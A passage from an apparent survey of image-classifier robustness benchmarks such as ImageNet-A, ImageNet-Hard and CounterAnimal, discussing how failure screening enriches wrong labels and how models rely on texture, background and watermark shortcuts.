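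Worst-frame accuracy can never be higher than anchor accuracy, so some drop is built into the measure. If a model were right on 95% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all 21 frames right only 0.95²¹ = 34% of the time. The observed drop is much smaller because models tend to get neighbouring frames right or wrong together. The remaining errors matter more in a program that acts on every frame than in one that combines its answers over a second of video, where correct answers on other frames can make up for a wrong one.

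### ImageNet-X: describing the validation images

*ImageNet-X* (2022) adds descriptions to all 50,000 original validation images and 12,000 training images, leaving the images and labels unchanged. The descriptions help researchers study which features of the validation images cause models to make errors, something the other test sets don't show.

Annotators saw each image next to three "prototypes" of its class, because it is hard to judge whether a dog's pose, for example, is unusual without something to compare it with. The prototypes were the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators ticked how the image differed from them, using a list of 16 factors that includes pose, size, background, colour, texture, lighting and various forms of occlusion (something blocking the view). Another factor, subcategory, covers cases such as a different breed within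 the same class. Annotators also described the differences in their own words.

To see which factors go with mistakes, the study compares error rates:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

If a model gets 20% of all images wrong and 30% of images with an unusual texture wrong, the ratio for texture is 1.5. Texture, subcategory and occlusion had the strongest links with errors. The pattern was similar across many kinds of model, but training choices could change it. For example, aggressive random cropping of the training images made models worse on small objects.

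A high ratio does not prove that the factor caused the mistakes. A bird behind leaves may also be small and dark, so the ratio for occlusion may include the effects of size and lighting. Wrong labels may also inflate some ratios, because annotators who compare a mislabelled photograph with three prototypes of the wrong class may well tick "subcategory" or "texture". Repeating the analysis with corrected labels would show how large this effect is.

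The descriptions also depend on one model, because the prototypes are images that ResNet-50 classifies easily. This seems to matter little for studying other models, since 115 more accurate models classified 99.4% of the prototypes correctly on average. But the factors don't predict which images people find hard. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues found no correlation between the ImageNet-X descriptions and the minimum time people needed to recognise an image.

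## Test sets made of images that models get wrong

ObjectNet and ImageNet-R chose in advance how their images would be unusual. Other groups have run existing models on a large pool of images and kept the ones the models got wrong. These test sets are very hard, but their scores are difficult to interpret because they depend on which models were used to select the images, and because a correct prediction counts as an error when the image is mislabeled.

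### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted a test set without the images that a model can get right from a simple cue, such as the green pasture behind a cow. They built ImageNet-A in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of the 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes, common backdrops such as "valley", and overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb".
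2. They downloaded photographs that users of Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other sites had tagged with these classes.
3. Two ResNet-50 networks, both limited to the 200 classes, classified ten crops of each photograph. The group deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
4. They kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, since some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common.
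5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the group started with 81,413 photographs. Screening them with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The students picked 80 of these and could have picked hundreds more with more time. The full set has 7,500 photographs, and the group estimated that the students could classify about 90% of them.

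Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of ImageNet's own images from these 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the screening, and a newly trained ResNet-50 each scored about 2%, so most of the failures were not specific to the two screening networks. AugMix, which had helped a good deal on ImageNet-C, raised accuracy only to 3.8%. Fine-tuning the network on 80% of ImageNet-A did not improve its accuracy on the remaining 20%.

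A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet did much better, at 28.2%. By 2026, the best of the 103 models that Guo tested correctly classified 91.5% of a random sample of ImageNet-A, so the set is no longer hard for the strongest models.

### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D

Part of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from how the photographs are framed. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged them and cropped to the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. To build a test set that stays hard even with the best possible framing, they made 324 versions of each candidate image, using 36 sizes and nine crop positions, and kept the image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every version. The candidates came from ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, along with validation images altered by six of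 ImageNet-C's corruptions.

This left 13,925 images. The group removed 295 that made no sense, such as an entirely black image labelled "great white shark". They removed another 2,280 with debatable labels and 370 from overlapping classes. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images still had label problems.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The researchers combined 113 ImageNet classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% of the pictures correctly, so they kept only those that three versions of CLIP and a supervised ResNet-50 all got wrong. One of these shows a bench in a swimming pool, which CLIP classified as swimming trunks. Graduate students and 679 crowd workers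 then checked the pictures, and the final set has 4,835.

ResNet-101, which was not one of the four, scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. Two multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, were given only two options per image, the correct class and one wrong class, so guessing would score 50%. Their smaller drops, of 30 and 17 points, are therefore not comparable with the others.

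### Low scores by construction

A failure screen is aimed at the models that built it. The effect is easy to see in results from Taesiri and colleagues:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32 (supervised) | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

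ResNet-50 and CLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50 comes last on ImageNet-A, behind even AlexNet, because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Likewise, CLIP comes last on ImageNet-Hard because that set consists of images CLIP got wrong. These rankings are therefore not evidence that AlexNet is more robust than ResNet-50 or CLIP.

Models similar to the screening model are also at a disadvantage. A version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images scored 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, and all 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models, scored below 16%. The best supervised model, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, although it also had the advantage of a much higher resolution.

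Low scores are more informative for models that were not used to select the images. Zhang and colleagues selected images that one to eight models all got wrong, then tested three other models on them. The more models they used for selection, the lower the three others scored, though the decline slowed after four. Different models therefore fail on many of the same images, but the result does not show why, since wrong labels would also make them fail together.

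The size of the drop is also weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. The first screen for ImageNet-A removed about 89% of the dragonfly photographs, mostly because a ResNet-50 got at least one crop right or came close. A test set made from the other 11% provides examples of failures, but no estimate of how common they are.

### Wrong labels among the survivors

Guo measured how many wrong labels a failure screen collects by applying such screens to ImageNet's validation images and checking the labels of the images they kept against ReImageNet, the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. The study used 103 public classifiers, and Guo built the main set of 482 screens from 66 supervised ones. Some screens required one model to fail, some required many to fail, and others required failures on several crops.

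Of all the images, 11.1% have a wrong label, but the share rises to 28% among those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong. All 66 models miss 1,892 images, and 61% of these have a wrong label. The percentages leave out images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. Another 26% have a correct label but show several classes. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single class for which no model gave a valid answer, which are the images that people building hard test sets want. With the older ReaL labels, the share of wrong labels among the images that all models miss is 69% instead of 61%.

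The share of wrong labels among the survivors depends on three quantities:

wrong share = base rate × survival of wrong labels / overall survival

The base rate is the share of wrong labels before screening. The two survival rates are the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the screen and the share of all images that pass. The formula is simple bookkeeping. If W of N images have wrong labels, S images survive, and V of the survivors have wrong labels, then

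(W/N) × (V/W) / (S/N) = V/S

ReImageNet reaches a clear judgement on whether the labels of 48,912 images are right, and finds 5,410 of them (11.1%) wrong. All 66 models fail on 1,833 of the 48,912 images (3.75%). This group includes about 1,118 of the wrongly labelled images, or 20.7% of them. About 61% of the images that every model gets wrong therefore have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images judged.

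The same counts show what happens when a screen becomes stricter:

| Screen | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| All 66 models fail | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

The stricter screen removes many correctly and wrongly labelled images, but it keeps a much smaller share of the correctly labelled ones. A wrongly labelled image is about three times as likely as a correctly labelled one to remain after screening with one model, and about 13 times as likely after screening with 66.

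Guo found that the wrong share depends mainly on how few images survive. For screens in which several models must all fail, the fitted curve is approximately

wrong share = base rate × 1.48 × (overall survival)^−0.42

Each time the number of images that pass a screen is halved, the share of them with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.34. When Guo applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to the validation images, 10.8% passed. The formula predicts that 0.111 × 1.48 × 0.108^−0.42, or about 42%, of these would have wrong labels, and the measured share was 41.4%. Under ImageNet-Hard's 324-crop rule, 3.3% of the images passed, and 53.6% of those had wrong labels, compared with the 47.3% predicted by a separate curve for zoom screens. These figures describe the screening rules before any human checking, so they are not the error rates of the published test sets.

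The study is a single-author preprint dated November 2026, and its code and per-image data are unreleased. Coding agents ran the experiments under Guo's direction. The central count should be easy to repeat, since the classifiers are public and researchers can request ReImageNet's labels. Until someone repeats it, the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the general effect, which follows arithmetically whenever models miss wrongly labelled images more often than correctly labelled ones.

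### Where the curve fails

The curve badly overestimates the share of wrong labels among images selected by ImageNet-A's rule. Guo applied a version of the rule that uses one ResNet-50 to the 10,000 validation images of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. The rule kept only 2.3% of the images, so the curve predicted that 60.4% of their labels would be wrong, but the measured figure was 24.1%.

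The shorter, 200-class list seems to explain this. It prevents many model mistakes, so fewer images pass the screen, but it removes correctly and wrongly labelled images at about the same rate. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the images passed and 28% of those had a wrong label, within 4 percentage points of the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, the curve underestimates the errors by about 10 points on average. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels contradict the most common human answer, but good models hardly ever misclassify a correctly labelled image. One of the strictest screens left 13 images, 7 of which had a wrong label.

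All 66 models misclassified the same 726 images in ImageNetV2. According to the relabelling by Anzaku and co-authors, 67% of these images have a wrong label, while the curve predicts 46%. Guo also had two multimodal language models judge the labels. By their judgments, 53% are wrong, while the curve predicts 58%, so it is unclear whether the curve is too low for ImageNetV2.

### Label errors in the published test sets

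Bad images were removed by hand from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard after screening, which could have undone much of the enrichment in bad images. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could match those images to their ReImageNet labels. Of the 5,464 matched images with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct answer among the classes that ImageNet-Hard accepts. This is about three times the rate in ImageNet as a whole, even though more than 2,500 doubtful images had already been removed from ImageNet-Hard.

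The rest of ImageNet-Hard has no such labels. A volunteer checked 200 of these images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could judge 143 of them and found a wrong label on 41% of those. The rate was highest for photographs from ObjectNet, where the volunteer may have rejected some correct labels because the object was unrecognisable.

For ImageNet-A, the same volunteer checked 200 images, reached a decision on 140, and found that 10% of those had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Guo concludes that ImageNet-A shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels. Careful selection by graduate students may be one reason. However, the sample is small, and the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a control test. Correcting for such misses gives 14% (interval 7% to 25%), compared with 6.5% for the same 200 classes in ImageNet, so moderate enrichment is still possible.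 If roughly one label in ten is wrong, a model scoring above 90% has almost nothing left to gain on this test set.

The two language models found only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer identified in ImageNet-A, although they had done much better on ImageNet's validation images. Automatic checks can evidently miss most of the errors in a screened test set.

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six derived test sets without relabelling them. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, and looked only at images for which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, they counted how often the shared answer was wrong according to ReImageNet. On each derived set, they counted how often it contradicted the label. They attributed the excess to wrong labels:

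minimum number of wrong labels = (disagreement on the derived set − error on ImageNet) × number of images with a shared answer

For ImageNet-A, the shared answer contradicted the label on 14.80% of 3,541 images, while the corresponding error on ImageNet was 2.57%. Subtracting the ImageNet error gives an estimate of (0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433 wrong labels.

| Test set | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of all images |
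|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

These figures are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the two models make the same mistake no more often on the derived sets than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for sketches, and more so for ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because models fail on them. The shared answer could also match any of several valid labels on ImageNet, but the derived sets mostly have one label per image. If both models name a second object that is really there, the method counts this towards its estimate of wrong labels.

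### What corrected labels change

Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts ReImageNet's classes as well as the original answers, and it raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only ReImageNet's classes and leaves out images that show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the remaining images, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The model gained credit for many images where it had been right and the original label wrong, but lost credit for almost as many where its answer had matched a wrong label.

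The ranking of the 103 models changed little. Under strict scoring, Kendall's τ was 0.93 (1 means identical rankings), and none of the top ten models moved more than two places. Better labels also do not remove the bias against the screening model, CLIP ViT-L/14, which ranked last on ImageNet-Hard with the original answers and 98th after lenient correction of the whole set.

Correcting a test set's answers can change conclusions about robustness. Guo calculated the effective robustness of 22 CLIP-style models on ImageNet-Hard, meaning how far their accuracy lies above or below what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. This measure averaged −3.7 points with the original answers and +2.1 with the corrected ones. On the half of the test set with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative, so the change of sign depends on corrections by language models. Even with corrected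 answers, ImageNet-Hard is a poor test for comparing CLIP-style models with supervised ones, because a CLIP model screened the images.

Some of the images selected because models get them wrong are correctly labelled and still hard. Of the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models had missed, Guo kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. The 36 models not used for screening averaged 22% accuracy on the full 5,735 and 44% on these 444, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 models had missed, only 41 passed the same check.

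## Spurious correlations: texture, background and watermarks

A failure screen finds images that models get wrong but does not explain the mistakes. A common explanation is that the model relied on something that usually appears with the object, such as the pasture behind a cow, and the photograph lacked it. The link between pastures and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data even though being in a pasture does not make an animal a cow. Researchers call a rule that depends on such a link a shortcut.

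### Why training rewards shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a small dataset in which the strength of each cue is known. Every picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The model has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

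A city background appears with 95% of city cars and 5% of country cars, so it is 19 times as common with city cars. A city background together with a city object is 19 × 19 = 361 times as common with city cars as with country cars. Suppose a car's shape favours "country" by 100 to 1, but both cues point to "city". If the two kinds of car are equally common, the combined odds are 361 to 100 for "city", which is the right answer for 78% of such training pictures. A model trained for accuracy should therefore let the surroundings outweigh the car unless the shape is very clear.

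| Background | Object beside the car | Share of training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 28.4% |

The accuracies are for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. It scores 97.6% on new pictures with the same mix as the training set, but far below 50% when both cues are misleading. Such pictures make up only one in 400 of the training set, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.25 percentage points of training accuracy.

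The model would score even higher if it recognised every car by its shape, but the shortcuts are easier to learn. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures in the validation set, although the backgrounds in that set carried no information about the car.

### Texture and shape

In ImageNet, an animal's fur or skin is often enough to identify it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on such surface patterns more than people do. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this did not prove that they relied more on texture, because they had been trained on photographs and might fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

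The group therefore made pictures in which the two cues conflict. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, gave a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 broad classes, using only source images that all four networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

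shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%.

To see whether training could change this, the group repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting set, Stylized ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81% and coped better than one trained on ImageNet with almost every distortion, though not with blur. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ImageNet-trained network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave an accuracy of 76.7%.

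A further experiment shows that local detail is enough to classify many ImageNet images. A network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and so cannot use an object's overall shape, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. When trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet, it reached 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

#### Where the preference comes from

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that architecture was not the main cause of texture bias. Networks trained on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted learned to name the shape at least as easily as the texture. In the cleanest test, the pictures were large letters made up of small letters, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in size.

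Much of the preference came from a standard training step that cuts a random piece out of each image and enlarges it. A piece may hold only part of the object, which makes the outline a less reliable cue. With centred crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images had larger effects when combined:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
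|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two steps raised the shape bias by 26 points but accuracy on sketches by less than one. A higher shape bias therefore does not reliably mean that a model is better at recognizing objects by their shape.

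#### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to how the pictures were made and shown. The "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline, and it fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

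They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones, for 20 people and several models.

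| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The claim about texture bias is well supported, since a better training recipe changes the same architecture's results a great deal. The claim about local shape is less secure because the tests remove texture and shape to different degrees. By the group's own measurements, a typical setting of the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may therefore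 drop more after shuffling only because shuffling removes more of the shape than smoothing removes of the texture.

Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, and they partly support the older view. When the texture is smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 loses about 20% of its accuracy and people lose about 2% of theirs. The gap is even larger in the 6 × 6 column, so this network depends more than people do on local detail of both kinds.

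Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are hard to recognise. With all 1,000 classes available, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

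Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate pictures of shapes and textures, using ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. They score each cue by averaging 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the model's full ranking of classes, so second place earns 1/2. On this test a standard ResNet-50 shows almost no preference, with texture getting 49% of its combined score, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict pictures.

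The new test measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, whereas a cue-conflict test shows which cue the model follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues also validated the new test partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, which is weak evidence if those expectations are wrong. The safest conclusion is that networks trained on ImageNet with older methods rely more on surface detail than people do, and that the exact percentages depend heavily on the test.

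### Background

For ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut the objects out of the photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves visible edges and other traces, which could lower accuracy by themselves. The group therefore compared two pasted versions, one with a background from another photograph of the same class and one with a background from a random class:

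background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The gap is 6.0 points for the first model and 14.3 for the second. Comparing original photographs directly with random-background images would have shown a 19.9-point drop for the first model, mostly due to the pasting. It is unclear why training on all 1,000 classes reduces the gap. Neither the finer classes nor the larger number of images explained much of the reduction.

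Backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information about what a photograph shows. Models trained only on pictures with the object removed classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, against 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a model needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted the images that the model classified correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. This figure is probably too high, since it also includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

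For 87.5% of the objects, the group found at least one background that made a model predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes a mistake. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, but their background gap tended to be smaller because they had improved even more at recognising the object.

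### Watermarks

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the validation photographs of cartons has one. Li and colleagues discovered that models use the watermark as a shortcut for recognizing cartons, and made ImageNet-W to test for this by laying a transparent watermark over every validation image. Its characters mean "shortcut" rather than naming a factory, since any similar text seems to affect models in the same way.

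ResNet-50's accuracy on the carton class rose from 48% to 88%, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Much of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop must have a cause other than the shortcut, because the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The other cause may be that the characters cover part of the object.

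Accuracy on the carton class is a more specific measure of the watermark's effect, but the class has only 50 validation images. The 12 to 16 points that CLIP-style models gained with the watermark amount to six to eight photographs. The evidence is better for models trained on LAION's web images than for OpenAI's own CLIP. On carton photographs, the watermark raised the probability of "carton" by 12 to 14 points for the LAION models and by less than 2 for OpenAI's. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with such watermarks in LAION, so training on more web data can teach models the same shortcut.

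### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

When UrbanCars pictures have labels for the background, a simple remedy is to discard training pictures until city and country backgrounds are equally common with each kind of car. Li and colleagues found that this removed the drop in accuracy caused by unusual backgrounds, but the drop caused by an unusual object beside the car grew from 11.3 points to 36.4. Balancing the objects instead increased the drop caused by unusual backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2. The unbalanced cue still predicts the class in 95% of the remaining pictures, and there are fewer pictures from which to learn the shape of a car.

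Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They report the same pattern on ImageNet, where they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with one cue altered:

| Altered in training | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss on stylized images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
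| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, with separate last layers | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

All figures are in percentage points, and smaller is better. Each remedy works on the cue it targets, but there is little evidence here that it increases reliance on the other cues. The rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons comes from three photographs, and the background gap changes by half a point or less. UrbanCars gives much stronger evidence, although its two cues are artificially powerful.

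The last row is the group's own method, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method cut the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9, but it only works for shortcuts that somebody has already identified.

### Finding unknown cues

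*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model that passes tests for known shortcuts may have switched to an untested one instead of using relevant features. Training data alone can't show which features are relevant either, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different cues will remain predictive on other data, according to a proof cited in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). Methods for finding new shortcuts therefore have people judge whether a cue belongs to the object.

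Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reduced the number of judgements by working with the units in the last hidden layer of a network, each of which responds to some visual pattern:

1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the patterns that activate its units are easier for people to interpret.
2. For each class, they multiplied a unit's average activation on images that the network assigned to the class by the unit's weight in the class score. They kept the five units with the largest products.
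3. People looked at the images that activated each unit most, with heat maps of where it responded. They marked the pattern as core if it was part of the object and as spurious if it only appeared alongside it, as fingers do with "Band Aid".
4. The heat maps of the marked units then located core and spurious regions in many other images without further human work.
5. To test any other model, they added noise to one kind of region and measured the loss of accuracy. A large loss from noise in spurious regions means that the model was using them.

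The last step is necessary because showing where a network responds does not prove that its accuracy depends on that region. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) changed the attention patterns of small vision transformers considerably and found no detectable change in their robustness.

To build *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) used these annotations to choose 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, including "balance beam", "dog sled" and "hockey puck". Annotators traced the outline of each object, so researchers can grey out the puck, leave the players and the ice, and check whether a model still predicts "hockey puck". The objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre, which may be why models learn the scene instead.

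In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for cues that can make a classifier predict a class when its object is absent. For each class, they calculated how much every unit of the last hidden layer contributed to the class score on each training image. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to separate these contributions into a few patterns per class. People inspected the images in which each pattern was strongest and picked out the patterns that responded to something other than the object. The group then collected new photographs that contain the cue but not the object, and called the dataset Spurious ImageNet.

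Models classify photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds even when no bird is present, and photographs of graffiti as freight cars. These photographs are stronger evidence of a fault than a heat map, because the answer is wrong whatever the model was responding to. But they cover only cues that the analysed network had learned and that people noticed, so other shortcuts could remain.

### CounterAnimal and the shortcuts of CLIP-style models

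Researchers found most of these cues in models trained on ImageNet. CLIP-style models are trained on web images, which contain different correlations, so they could do well on tests built around these cues and still have shortcuts of their own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset to look for those shortcuts.

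They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist and sorted each class by background. For each of 45 classes, they then chose two backgrounds, one on which a CLIP-style model trained on LAION was much more accurate than on the other. They called the easier background "common" and the harder one "counter". The model correctly classified about 98% of the polar bear photographs with snow and 71% of those with grass.

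Other CLIP-style models, including some with different architectures and training data, also lost accuracy on the counter backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet lost less. Larger CLIP-style models and better-filtered training data reduced the loss but did not remove it.

CounterAnimal is good evidence that training on web images does not prevent background shortcuts, since most of the CLIP-style models that showed them were not used to choose the backgrounds. It is poor evidence that CLIP-style models have more of these shortcuts than ImageNet models. The backgrounds were chosen because a CLIP-style model did badly on them, which biases the test against similar models, as in ImageNet-Hard. If a ResNet-50 had been used to choose the pairs, the ranking might well have been reversed. The photographs may also differ in more than the background, for example in how far away the animal is.

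### Objects cut out of their context

Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around objects in ImageNet's validation images, which allow a more general test that does not require choosing a particular cue. They cropped the images in three ways. The first set consists of tight crops, which contain one box each and cover 33% of the image on average. The second keeps only the largest box in each image. For the third, they expanded each box as far as possible without touching another box, so each crop shows a single labelled object with most of its surroundings and covers 82% of the image on average.

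| Model | Whole image | All tight crops | Largest object, tight crop | One object with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.4% | 58.0% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (CLIP-style) | 89.0% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on all tight crops and 13.6 on crops that keep the context, while Gemma 4 loses 15.7 and 9.6. Volkov and colleagues take this as a sign that supervised models depend on the scene and that multimodal language models are much more robust. However, Gemma 4 starts from a much lower accuracy. The two models are almost level on tight crops, and EVA-02 is at least 10 points ahead on the other two sets.

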